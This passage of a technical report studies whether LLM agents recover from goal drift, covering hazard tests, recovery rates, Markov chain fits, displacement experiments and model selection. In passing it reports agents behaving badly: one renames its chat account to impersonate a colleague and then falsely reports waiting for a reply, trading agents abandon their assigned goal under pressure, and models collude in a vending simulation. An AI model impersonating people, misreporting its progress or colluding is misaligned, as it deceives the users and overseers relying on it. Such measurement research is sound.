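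Zhao applied the test to two public releases of METR's data, with 41,629 and 24,008 runs. No model's 95 per cent interval was entirely within the range for a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. In the older release, the intervals for the five most capable models were entirely within the range for a rising hazard. For GPT-5 the factor was 1.23, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.45. Zhao also cites Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that requiring four successes instead of one shortens the time horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4, whereas a constant hazard would shorten it by a factor of 4.

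These results undercut the claim that METR's data show falling risk within tasks, but they are weaker evidence that risk rises. In the newer release, none of the ten most capable models had a clear result when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. Runs that share a temporary server problem fail together, which makes the hazard seem to rise. Zhao therefore compared runs started at different times, but this doesn't remove problems that persist. The case for rising risk also still depends on the prefix assumption. Without it, a factor below 2 may only mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than human time.

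Runs can differ even on the same task. Researchers at Princeton found that agents choose similar types of action each time but vary in the order of actions and the amount of computation they use. Suppose that each run first chooses at random between a sound plan with a hazard of 1 per cent and a poor plan with a hazard of 10 per cent. The runs with poor plans fail first, so the hazard on this one task falls from 5.5 to 1.5 per cent, just as it did for the mixture of tasks. But one run's survival doesn't help predict which plan another run will choose, so the comparison of two runs would wrongly suggest that each run becomes safer.

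If the logs show which plan each run adopted, an analyst can check whether the hazard still falls among runs with the same plan. If the plans are hard to classify, researchers can copy a run's context and working files at, say, step 5 and continue the run several times, so that all the continuations share a plan. If continuations of the same run predict each other's survival better than separate runs of the task do, differences that arose in the first five steps explain at least part of the fall in hazard.

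## Testing whether an agent can recover

A bad state is absorbing if runs that enter it never leave. A hazard rate only describes how runs enter the state, so the most direct test for absorption is to keep logging after drift begins and count how often runs recover.

### Counting returns

Call a step drifted if the drift score is above the chosen threshold. The estimated return rate is the number of returns divided by the number of drifted steps. Suppose the logs contain 60 drifted steps and no return. The estimate is zero, but a small positive rate could easily give the same result. If the chance of return is $r$ at every step, 60 steps pass without a return with probability $(1-r)^{60}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

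$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} = 0.049,$$

so at 95 per cent confidence the return rate could be as high as 5 per cent per step. A state with that rate lasts 20 steps on average, which is hardly permanent. A handy approximation for the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of drifted steps. Getting it down to 1 per cent takes 300 drifted steps without a return.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that needed information from a colleague. It renamed its own chat account after that colleague, Alex Turner, sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Going 81 turns without a return is compatible with a return rate of 3.6 per cent per turn and an average wait of 27 turns, so the run doesn't establish absorption, even though it looks like a clear case.

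If the return rate is the same in every run and constant over time, 60 steps from one run provide as much information about it as five steps from each of twelve runs. Otherwise, either sample can be misleading, because the single run may be unusually stuck and the twelve short stretches can't contain a return that takes longer than five steps.

One real return shows that a state isn't absorbing, but measurement noise can produce false returns as easily as false crossings. If the threshold is 0.20 and the judging errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, an agent stuck at a true score of 0.30 will appear to return at least once in about three quarters of 60-step stretches. Counting only returns that last two consecutive steps lowers this to about 3 per cent.

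### Logs that rule out recovery

If logging stops at the first failure, as in the marshmallow experiment, there are no drifted steps to count, so the upper limit on the return rate is 100 per cent. Every failed run then ends in the failed state, which makes absorption true by definition. Labels can have the same effect. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), annotators mark only the first mistake in each run, so the labels don't show whether the agent corrected it.

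Studying only failed runs causes a less obvious version of the problem. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31 per cent of them, an agent or a tool flagged that something had gone wrong, but no response removed the error. This is weaker evidence of absorption than it seems, because if the agents had removed the error, the run would probably have succeeded and would not have been in the sample.

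Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, marked the step in each of 1,184 failed coding runs after which the agent made no successful recovery. Half of the runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and had passed this lock-in point by about step 12. The researchers define "unrecoverable" to mean only that they observed no recovery. Any failed run has such a point, even if the agent is good at correcting itself. For example, an agent might make an error at 10 per cent of its error-free steps and have a 30 per cent chance of correcting an existing error at each step. In the long run, it would be in error a quarter of the time. If a run fails whenever it ends during an error, every failed run contains a final, uncorrected error, even though the chance of correction was 30 per cent throughout.

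### Recovery rates of recent agents

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that operate desktop programs and websites. It counted an error as recovered once the log showed that the error no longer hindered the task. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) instead saved 129 situations immediately after an agent's mistake, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line, and had up to twelve models continue from each. The table gives rates of recovery without outside help.

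| Model | Errors | Study | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop tasks | Duan and colleagues | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop tasks | Duan and colleagues | 60.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop tasks | Duan and colleagues | 45.6% |
| GPT-5 | Web tasks | Duan and colleagues | 32.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Saved mistakes | Dokme and colleagues | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Saved mistakes | Dokme and colleagues | 3% |

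The newest model in the table has one of the lowest rates, so the differences clearly depend on more than the models. Dokme and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires the agent to finish the task and, if there is a user, to admit the mistake. But even when they counted only whether the agent corrected the error, the rate was 21 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol and 2 per cent across all twelve models. The type of error probably matters more than the definition. An agent that clicks on the wrong field can see the mistake in the next screenshot, but one that changes the wrong customer's record gets a message that the change succeeded.

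Some of the saved mistakes are permanent because of the environment. In 15 of the 129 situations, the researchers proved that no available action could undo the error, so the state is absorbing for any agent. In another 57, they showed that a fix existed by carrying one out. No model corrected 12 of these 57 errors, even when given a repair plan. Telling the models that they had made an error, or even where it was, hardly changed the average correction rate, while giving them a repair plan raised it from 2 to 11 per cent.

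Corrections don't always last. In one of the three task collections, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected the error with the help of a plan later undid the correction. In another, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own tests had left the original error in place. Researchers who measure recovery by task success would count all 40 as recovered.

Most of the recoveries that Duan and colleagues timed were fast. On desktop tasks, the median was two steps, but the slowest took 78. A constant return rate can't explain both figures. For example, a rate of 30 per cent per step gives a median of two steps, but the chance of an error lasting even 40 steps is then less than one in a million. Agents must therefore correct some errors much more slowly than others, and some errors counted as "not recovered" may only have needed a longer run. A Kaplan-Meier curve for the time from error to recovery would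 account for this by treating errors that remain when the run ends as censored.

The researchers also found that after an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type but only 47.5 per cent of those of a different type. They suggest that agents learn from the first recovery. The difference could also arise because the same-type figure includes only types of error the agent has already recovered from once, which favours types that are easy to fix. It would be fairer to compare that figure with the recovery rate for the same types of error when they first occur.

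Recovery rates also depend on how long researchers wait. *GTAGym* (2026), a test of agents that play a commercial video game, counts a recovery only if it happens within ten decisions of the first error, and finds recoveries in 179 of 565 cases, or 31.7 per cent. If the return rate were constant, agents would recover at a rate of 3.7 per cent per decision, and a window of 20 decisions would give a recovery rate of 53 per cent for the same agents.

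Measured recovery also depends on what the agent has to return to. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) reports that two web agents returned to the path a human had taken through the task after 31 and 36 per cent of their deviations from it. An agent that never rejoins the human's path may have found another way to reach the goal.

None of these figures measures goal drift itself. An agent that notices it has typed into the wrong field has good reason to correct the mistake, but one that has started pursuing another goal may see nothing to correct.

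### Absorbing chains fitted to logs

The absorbing Markov chain from the beginning of the report is a more formal way to estimate returns. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, a program that fits such a chain to agent logs.

The program first describes each step by a list of features, such as the type of tool, whether the step is a retry and any error code. A clustering algorithm then groups similar steps, and each cluster becomes a state. Next, the program counts how often each state follows each other state. With $c_{ij}$ transitions from state $i$ to state $j$, $c_i$ transitions out of $i$ in total (including those that end the run) and $m$ clusters, the estimated transition probability is

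$$\hat Q_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{c_i+m+2}.$$

The 2 stands for the two absorbing states, success and failure. The added 1 keeps any probability from being exactly zero. If there are two clusters and 60 drifted steps without a return, the program estimates a return rate of 1/64 instead of zero, only because of the formula.

From the matrix $Q$ of transitions among the clusters, the program calculates the fundamental matrix, $N = (I-Q)^{-1}$. Its entry $N_{ij}$ is the average number of steps that a run starting in state $i$ spends in state $j$ before it ends. Take an invented chain with two states, on goal and drifted, in which every run has a 5 per cent chance of ending at each step. An agent on goal drifts with a probability of 5 per cent, and a drifted agent returns with a probability of 10 per cent:

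$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} 0.90 & 0.05 \\ 0.10 & 0.85 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad N = \begin{bmatrix} 15 & 5 \\ 10 & 10 \end{bmatrix}.$$

A run that starts on goal therefore averages 15 steps on goal and 5 drifted. If drifted agents never returned, the second row of $Q$ would be 0 and 0.95, and the same run would average 10 steps in each state.

Both versions are absorbing chains, because every run eventually ends. TraceToChain could fit either one perfectly, but drift is absorbing only in the second. A good fit with success and failure as the absorbing states is therefore not evidence that goal drift is absorbing. A test for that should use the estimated probability of moving from drifted to on goal, and its uncertainty.

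The clusters also need to separate drifted steps from the others, and the features above may well fail to do this. A trading agent calls the same tool whether it buys oil stocks or wind power, so both purchases would fall into the same cluster. Adding the drift score to the features would help.

TraceToChain checks the fit in two ways. One check uses the Akaike information criterion, which weighs the likelihood of the data against the number of parameters, to compare the ordinary, first-order chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state also depends on the state before the present one. In the two-state example, a second-order chain has eight free parameters instead of four, so it scores better only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than four. The other check uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the predicted and actual times to success among the successful runs. In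 15 simulated datasets with second-order memory, the comparison of orders rejected the first-order chain every time, while the test of success times never did.

The paper's main evidence comes from seven simulated agent frameworks with 400 runs each. The program fitted a chain to half of each framework's runs and predicted, for every step up to 50, the share of the other half that would have succeeded by then. The largest error was 0.053, about as small as one could expect with 200 test runs. But the simulated runs were generated from an absorbing chain, with noise added to the features, so the result shows that the program can recover such a chain when one exists. The paper warns that real agent logs may not have this form.

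### Tasks with different return rates

Mixing tasks can break the Markov property even if it holds on each task, because the sorting that lowers pooled failure rates also lowers pooled return rates. Suppose equally many runs drift on each half of the tasks, and drifted agents return with a probability of 20 per cent per step on one half and 2 per cent on the other. The average return rate among runs still drifted falls from 11 per cent at the first drifted step to about 4 per cent after ten. The pooled chance of return therefore depends on how long the agent has been drifted, which the present state doesn't include.

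If the analyst follows every run until it returns, the pooled return rate is 3.6 per cent per step, which implies an average stay of about 28 steps. The true averages are 5 steps on half of the tasks and 50 on the other half.

Comparing first- and second-order chains would probably detect this mixture in a large dataset, because the return rate is 11 per cent just after the agent has drifted and 3.4 per cent at all later drifted steps combined. But the comparison can't identify the cause, because agents that really become more entrenched the longer they drift would give the same result. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* advises splitting the logs into groups when the test fails. If the return rate is constant within each task, the mixture was responsible.

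The paper also proves that two runs sharing a hidden condition, such as the difficulty of the task, both succeed at least as often as two independent runs with the same average success rate. The same holds for recoveries. In the example, 54 per cent of drifted runs return within ten steps. Two drifted runs on the same task would both return 42 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent if all tasks were alike.

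### Displacing an agent

Researchers can also push an agent away from its goal in some runs, leave other runs alone as a control group, and watch whether the pushed agent comes back. If the push raises the drift score by $\delta$, the average difference between the two groups after $k$ steps is $\delta\varphi^k$ under mean reversion and still $\delta$ under a random walk. Because they choose when and how far to push the agent, researchers don't have to wait for rare natural deviations.

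The difference between the groups can shrink even if no agent recovers. Suppose the push puts agents into an absorbing state, which the control runs also enter with a hazard of 2 per cent per step. After 34 steps, half of the control runs are in the same state, so the average difference has halved, although no displaced agent has left it. Plotting the two groups separately would show this.

Counting individual returns can also mislead, because random walks return by chance. If a push displaces an unbounded random walk by ten times its typical step, about 30 per cent of runs will return to their pre-push level at least once within 100 steps. About as many will move equally far in the other direction. A real pull towards the goal should produce many more returns than moves of the same size away from it, but this comparison is unreliable if the end of the scale restricts movement.

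An alternative is to wait until an agent goes wrong by itself, save that step and continue from it many times. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, using 47 failed runs of a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B. They rebuilt the agent's files and context at selected steps and ran about 331 continuations per failed run. The share of continuations from a step that pass the task's tests estimates the agent's chance of success from that step. Although they selected only failed runs, they counted all the continuations, so the estimates include recoveries.

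The study defines the point of no return as the first step from which the upper confidence limit on the chance of success stays below 15 per cent. All 47 runs had one, which is unsurprising because a failed run has no chance of success left when it ends. The definition is also weaker than the name suggests, because 24 failures in 24 continuations are enough to bring the limit below 15 per cent but are still consistent with a success rate of 10 per cent.

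The agent had a budget of 100 steps, so its chance of success could fall late in a run because few steps remained. Shen and colleagues repeated some continuations with the full budget to isolate this effect. A test of recovery from drift should likewise give every continuation the same number of further steps, wherever in the run it starts.

They also asked four judge models to mark the first mistake in each failed run. At 66 per cent of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success didn't drop. Either the agent usually recovered from these mistakes or the steps were harmless, so a judge's label is a doubtful place to start counting drifted steps.

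### Taking over a drifted run

Menon and colleagues ran the experiments closest to goal drift. They gave newer models the history of a trading run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and each model continued the run for ten steps. In one condition, the new model took over after 30 steps of pressure to abandon the profit goal. In two others, GPT-4o mini had first pursued low emissions for 16 or 32 steps, as instructed, and then failed to switch to profit for another ten. The table shows which models consistently returned to a drift score of zero.

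| Model | After 30 steps of pressure | After the 16-step detour | After the 32-step detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | No | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | No | Yes | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with or without thinking | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No |

The models failed to recover in different ways. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model adopted GPT-4o mini's drift and mostly moved further from the goal. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but didn't fully pursue it. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same model.

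Each model had ten runs in the pressure condition. Ten recoveries out of ten would still be consistent with a true recovery rate as low as 74 per cent. If none of a model's ten runs had returned, the 100 drifted steps would still be consistent with a return rate as high as 3 per cent per step, or an average stay of 33 steps in the drifted state. All of these runs continued the same GPT-4o mini history, so the experiment can't show how much recovery depends on the particular history.

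After the long detour, most models put their new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. The system prompt told them to use the whole budget, including earlier investments, so Menon and colleagues reasonably count this as drift. But counting it makes the drift score slow to recover. Suppose every quarter has the same budget, prices don't change and the agent inherits only the wrong stocks. If it buys correctly for ten quarters but never sells, its score is still 0.72 after the 16-step detour and 0.81 after the 32-step one. The researchers found more drift after the longer detour, and this arithmetic would produce some of that difference. Scoring each quarter's purchases separately from the portfolio would show whether the agent's current decisions had recovered.

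The same researchers built a second simulation, in which the agent orders the queue in a hospital emergency room and is supposed to put insured patients first. The drift score is the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. Recovery was much more common than in the first simulation. Only Qwen3-235B still showed noticeable drift after pressure, and only it and the standard Gemini model did after a detour.

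Menon and colleagues suggest that the reason could be the simpler task, the different length of the runs or the models' own preferences about the values involved. Another possible reason is that up to four patients leave the queue at each step and take any earlier mistakes with them. The emergency room score would then move back towards zero even if the agent didn't try to correct anything. A stock, by contrast, stays in the portfolio until the agent sells it.

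In a third experiment, each model inherited its own history. After the model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Runs almost always followed one goal or the other completely. This looks more like a jump between two states than a gradual pull, although a task with only two goals encourages this pattern.

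### How much undisturbed runs differ

Most displaced agents won't return to exactly where they would otherwise have been, because even undisturbed runs diverge. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) measured this divergence in 30-step loops that fed GPT-4o mini's output back to it. Kaplanski disturbed some loops partway through and sorted the final texts into clusters. Two identical, undisturbed runs ended in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time. Disturbed runs ended in a different cluster from their undisturbed twins up to 67 per cent of the time, so the disturbance accounts for only about 32 of those 67 percentage points. If an agent's displaced runs differ from control runs about 35 per cent of the time, it has recovered as fully as this method can measure.

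The software that manages the model's memory also affected persistence. After a disturbance of the same size, about half of the loops were still outside their original cluster at the end when the software kept the full history, compared with about 36 per cent when it kept only the last 12,000 characters. Persistence $\varphi$ is therefore a property of the whole agent, including its memory rule. When researchers hand a drifted history to a new model, the old mistakes continue to disturb it for as long as the software keeps them in its context.

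The size of the scoring window also affected measured persistence. Under the stricter measure, a loop persists only if it stays in the cluster it entered right after the disturbance. With the short memory, persistence by this measure was 16 per cent when Kaplanski clustered the last six or seven steps together and 27 per cent when only the last reply counted.

Finally, an effect can disappear when runs are longer. After 30 steps, there was an apparent dip of 14.3 percentage points in how often the effects of large disturbances lasted. When Kaplanski extended the runs by 50 steps, the dip shrank to 3.9 points and its confidence interval included zero. If a recovery test measures the return rate at only one step, the result may depend mostly on which step was chosen, so it's better to report the rate at several steps.

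### Agents stuck in long simulations

The best-known examples of stuck agents come from *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. Every model tested had runs that went off course. Typically, the agent misunderstood its situation, such as by believing that an order had already arrived, and then got stuck in a loop on a side issue or gave up the business. These breakdowns usually came well after the agent's context window had filled up, so that was not the direct cause.

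*Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls an agent's transition to incoherent looping a "meltdown" and detects it from the entropy of recent tool calls, a measure of how varied they are. The detector looks for the start of a meltdown, but applying the same rule to the rest of the run would also show when, if ever, the agent's behaviour returned to normal.

Results for newer models don't include recovery rates. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the current version lasts a simulated year, adds late deliveries and dishonest suppliers, and scores each model by its average final balance over five runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a competition between three models in which Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. An agent that spent two months stuck in a loop and then resumed trading could end with the same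 balance as one that traded poorly all year. Daily records of orders and sales could show the difference, and five year-long runs would contain 1,825 days in which to look for stuck periods and count how many ended.

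## Fitting the three models together and designing a study that can separate them

Each of the earlier tests takes one model as its null hypothesis. In a short run, the tests can fail to reject any of the three models, which leaves the analyst with no ranking of them. Suppose a mean-reverting agent with $\varphi = 0.9$ runs for 50 steps and spends the last ten above the threshold. The Dickey-Fuller test will usually fail to reject the random walk, and the KPSS test may well not reject stationarity either. Ten drifted steps without a return are compatible with an absorbing state, but also with a return rate of up to 26 per cent per step.

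A model's likelihood is the probability density it assigns to the scores in the log. An analyst can compare the three models directly by computing their likelihoods on the same data, provided that each model also allows for noise and for differences between tasks.

### Building the joint model

Let $Y_{ijt}$ be the recorded score at step $t$ of run $j$ on task $i$. The first layer separates the score from the agent's hidden drift:

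$$Y_{ijt} = D_{ijt} + u_{ijt},$$

where $u_{ijt}$ is measurement noise with variance $\rho^2$. The second layer describes how the hidden drift moves:

$$D_{ij,t+1} = m_{ij} + \varphi\,(D_{ijt}-m_{ij}) + \beta x_{ijt} + e_{ij,t+1}.$$

Here $x_{ijt}$ stands for anything the log records from outside, such as a reminder, and $\beta$ is its effect. Statisticians call this a state-space model. The third layer lets typical levels differ:

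$$m_{ij} = m + a_i + b_{ij},$$

with one random effect $a_i$ for the task and another, $b_{ij}$, for the run. The run effect covers cases such as an agent that chose a poor plan at the start. Persistence and shock size can vary between tasks in the same way.

The last layer is optional. It adds a state $S_{ijt}$, which is 0 at first and switches to 1 with hazard $h$. In state 1 the typical level becomes $J$, and the agent returns to state 0 with probability $r$ per step. The hazard needs its own task effect, because otherwise differences in frailty would look like a risk that falls over time. The models of drift are then special cases:

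| Model | $\varphi$ | Hazard $h$ | Return rate $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusive | 1 | 0 | none |
| Mean-reverting | below 1 | 0 | none |
| Absorbing | below 1 | above 0 | 0 |
| Two states with recovery | below 1 | above 0 | above 0 |

The hidden state matters because a low score doesn't prove that an agent has recovered. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) describes an agent that pursues an attacker's sub-goal but happens to query the correct interface on the way. Its behaviour briefly looks faithful to the task, then drifts again. In the joint model, one low score among many high ones barely changes the estimated state.

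For the first two models, the Kalman filter calculates the likelihood. At each step it forecasts the next score, compares the forecast with the recorded score and updates its estimate of the hidden drift. If the forecast error is $v_t$ and its predicted variance is $F_t$, the log-likelihood of a run is

$$\ln L = -\tfrac12\sum_t\left[\ln(2\pi F_t)+\frac{v_t^2}{F_t}\right].$$

For a random walk with noise as large as its steps, the filter soon moves its estimate a constant 62 per cent of the way towards each new score. Without a noise term in the model, the estimate would move all the way.

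An absorbing state adds little computation because a 50-step run can enter it at any of 50 steps or never. The analyst runs the filter for each of these 51 possible histories and adds up their likelihoods, each weighted by the history's probability. If the agent can also leave the state, there are $2^{50}$ possible histories, and the analyst has to approximate the sum.

### Information criteria and held-out prediction

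A model with more parameters almost always fits better, so the comparison needs a penalty. With $k$ parameters, $n$ observations and maximum likelihood $L$, the usual criteria are

$$\mathrm{AICc} = 2k - 2\ln L + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln L.$$

The best model by AICc or BIC is the one with the lowest value. AICc is the Akaike information criterion (AIC) corrected for small samples. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, penalises extra parameters more heavily than the uncorrected AIC for samples of eight or more observations.

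The invented mean-reverting series at the beginning of the report shows that ten steps can be too few to tell the models apart. The best-fitting random walk has a shock variance of 0.0248. The best mean-reverting fit has a shock variance of 0.0150 and a persistence of 0.22, although the true persistence is 0.5. With nine changes, the mean-reverting model lowers $-2\ln L$ by 4.5 but has two more parameters. The penalty for those parameters is 4 under uncorrected AIC and 4.4 under BIC, so mean reversion scores slightly better on both. Under AICc the penalty is 8.2, so the random walk scores better.

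BIC's penalty per parameter depends on $n$, and it's unclear what $n$ should be in a study with many runs. A study of 40 tasks with 25 runs of 50 steps each has 50,000 scores, but only 40 tasks from which to estimate how much tasks differ. The penalty is 10.8 if $n$ is 50,000 and 3.7 if $n$ is 40. If these two penalties select different models, the data aren't enough to choose between them.

The penalties also assume a short list of candidates. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (Gerardos, 2025) compared ways of picking the right equation from large libraries of possible terms. A criterion whose penalty grows with the size of the library was more reliable than AIC, BIC or cross-validation. It subtracts $\ln(n_0/p)$ from the log-likelihood for each parameter, where $n_0$ is the number of terms in the library and $p$ is the tolerated error rate. With 20 optional terms and $p = 0.05$,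 the penalty is about 6 for each term kept, compared with 1 under AIC.

Held-out prediction compares the models without counting their parameters. The analyst fits each model to some of the tasks and scores its forecasts on the others. All runs of a task must be on the same side of the split, since otherwise the model can learn the task's level from its other runs. The forecasts should also extend many steps ahead. When the true process is mean-reverting with $\varphi = 0.95$, the random walk's squared error is only 2.6 per cent larger than the best possible at one step ahead, but 47 per cent larger at 20 steps.

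### The boundary at φ = 1

The ordinary likelihood-ratio test doubles the difference in log-likelihood and rejects the simpler model if the result exceeds 3.84, the 5 per cent critical value of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This threshold assumes that the estimate can fall on either side of the null value and that its errors are roughly normal, but neither assumption holds when the simpler model is a random walk.

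If the analyst rules out values above 1, the best fit lies exactly at $\varphi = 1$ in about half of all samples of random walks, and the likelihood difference is zero. With many pooled runs and known starting scores, the test then rejects a true random walk only 2.5 per cent of the time. In a single run, the Dickey-Fuller bias instead raises the rejection rate, and its effect is much larger. Enders's figures for 50-step random walks imply that the likelihood-ratio test would wrongly choose mean reversion over a random walk with a trend about 30 per cent of the time. BIC would do so about as often, and AICc in roughly half of all runs.

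The hazard also has a boundary at zero, where the problem is worse. If no run ever enters the bad state, its level $J$ has no effect on the data and can't be estimated, so the chi-squared theory doesn't apply at all. The practical remedy in both cases is to simulate the null model and take the threshold from the simulations.

### What happened in evolutionary biology

Biologists have for decades compared random-walk and mean-reverting models of traits such as body size in related species. Under Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, two species tend to differ more the longer ago their lineages split. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model adds a pull towards an optimal trait value.

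Cooper, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models*, measured how often the ordinary likelihood-ratio test finds mean reversion that isn't there. They simulated 56,000 evolutionary trees with 25 to 1,000 species and let a trait evolve on each by Brownian motion. They also added error to some of the data. An error of 1 per cent means extra variance equal to 1 per cent of what the trait accumulates from the root of the tree to the present. The table shows how often the test selected mean reversion on one type of tree, in which no species die out.

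| Species | No error | 1% error | 5% error | 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.5% | 15.7% | 31.8% | 47.8% |
| 100 | 7.8% | 25.1% | 80.7% | 95.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.9% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |

More data corrects the false preference for mean reversion when there is no measurement error, but makes it worse when there is. This is because a large sample can detect even a small departure from pure Brownian motion, and mean reversion is the only alternative being tested. Cooper and colleagues point out that the test is right to reject Brownian motion in this case, but for a reason unrelated to evolution. The shape of the tree also mattered. When new species appeared ever faster towards the present, the test wrongly preferred mean reversion 19.1 per cent of the time with 25 species and still did so 6.9 per cent of the time with 1,000.

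Bayesian model comparison helped only with the first problem. It wrongly chose mean reversion in 2.1 per cent of the error-free datasets with 25 species and almost never in larger ones. With 5 per cent error and 100 species, it did so in 36 per cent of datasets.

Half of the published datasets that Cooper and colleagues surveyed had 58 species or fewer. Cooper, Thomas and FitzJohn blamed poor communication in *Shedding light on the 'dark side' of phylogenetic comparative methods* (2016). Software had made such models easy to fit, while the tools for checking a fit were harder to use and less well documented.

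Grabowski, Pienaar and colleagues (2023), in *A Cautionary Note on "A Cautionary Note"*, replied that the warning had done more harm than good because journal reviewers were citing it as proof that the method was faulty. They argued that an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process with a very long half-life behaves like Brownian motion, so choosing the "wrong" model hardly matters in that case. Researchers should look at the estimated half-life and its uncertainty instead of the test result.

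To show this, they repeated the error-free simulations with 1,200 datasets. They counted a conclusion as seriously wrong only if the estimated half-life and the upper end of its support interval (the range of values that fit almost as well) were both shorter than the height of the tree, which is the time from its root to the present. If the upper end was between one and three tree heights, they counted the conclusion as wrong but visibly uncertain. Summing their table gives 80 datasets in which the likelihood-ratio test wrongly rejected Brownian motion. Only 11 of these led to a seriously wrong conclusion and another 19 to an uncertain one. The worst case was a type of tree with 25 species, where the test was wrong in 8 of 50 datasets and the conclusion was seriously wrong in one.

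Grabowski and colleagues replied that standard software can include measurement error in the model, and reported that doing so reduced the problem in a supplementary simulation. They also criticised the original study for testing only models with a single optimum, when the method is mainly used to compare optima between environments.

The reply is convincing about error-free data, and its advice is easy to apply here. In a 50-step log, a half-life as long as the run corresponds to $\varphi = 0.986$. Above that value, a random walk and mean reversion differ little within the run, so reporting a half-life with its interval is more useful than choosing one model. The interval also shows whether the data allow the models' forecasts for step 300 to differ.

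However, checking the half-life does not protect against unmodelled noise, so the model still needs a noise term. For example, 25 random walks of 50 steps might have noise as large as one step, which is an error of only 2 per cent by the biologists' measure. A model without a noise term would estimate a persistence of about 0.96, or a half-life of 17 steps, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 13 to 25 steps. These values are all well below the length of the run, so the rule would wrongly count the result as strong evidence of a pull.

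The error rates for species data don't carry over to agent logs. Related species share much of their history, so 100 species contain less information than 100 independent measurements, and their ancestors' traits are usually unknown. An agent's runs are independent unless they share a script, and the log contains the starting score. Researchers can also rescore an agent's log and, unlike biologists studying evolution, collect more runs.

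### Fossil series

Fossils provide a closer parallel, because a sequence of fossils from one lineage is a time series. In 2007 the palaeontologist Gene Hunt fitted three models to more than 250 such series by maximum likelihood and compared them with AICc. The models were directional change (a random walk with a trend), an unbiased random walk (no trend), and stasis (independent variation around a fixed level, which corresponds to $\varphi = 0$). The method also allows for the error in each average, which researchers can calculate from the number of fossils and the variation among them.

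Directional change was the best-supported model in only about 5 per cent of the series, and the rest were split almost equally between random walks and stasis. Before Hunt's work, palaeontologists had often argued over single lineages, or tested each one against a random walk and debated what a failure to reject it meant. Hunt's approach gave them the share of lineages that each model described best.

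Agent researchers could similarly estimate the share of tasks on which drift is diffusive, mean-reverting or absorbing. They would need to add a model with an absorbing state, which Hunt's list doesn't include. They should also expect AICc to select the wrong model for some tasks, because it always ranks one model first, even when a series is short, as fossil series often are.

### Agent research that assumes the answer

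Some work on agents assumes one of the models instead of testing it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes written rules that software checks at every turn, prompting the agent again if it breaks one of the softer rules. The paper defines drift under such a contract as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process in which the contract's correction supplies the pull $\gamma$ and the typical level is $\alpha/\gamma$, where $\alpha$ is the natural rate of drift. The paper's bounds on drift follow from this definition, so they hold for real agents only if the definition fits how those agents drift.

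To test the prediction, Bhardwaj ran 12-turn conversations about financial advice with four language models. Each model had 30 conversations with the contract and 30 without it. In the results section, Bhardwaj reports an $R^2$ of 0.49 to 0.75 for the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck fit and no fit for any other drift model. The conversations without a contract have no drift score, because the score measures departure from the contract. The experiment therefore can't test the paper's hypothesis that drift grows without limit when nothing corrects it.

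The scores don't look much like mean reversion, in which an average that starts below its resting level should rise quickly at first and then slow down. For GPT-5.2, the average drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and reached 0.169 by turn 12. The average over all 12 turns was 0.109, so the last four must have averaged about 0.161. Most of the rise therefore came almost immediately after turn 8, which is closer to a jump than to a gradual return to equilibrium. The reported $R^2$ values are also consistent with a jump, since a straight line fitted to a pure jump after the eighth of 12 turns has an $R^2$ of 0.67.

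Another experiment in the paper removed the correction. If the contract's prompts supply the pull $\gamma$, average drift should rise at least somewhat without them. For each of the four models, average drift was the same to three decimals with and without the prompts, and in three further conditions that removed other parts of the contract. Five separate samples of 30 conversations should differ by more than that by chance, so the drift scores may not be as independent as the paper describes.

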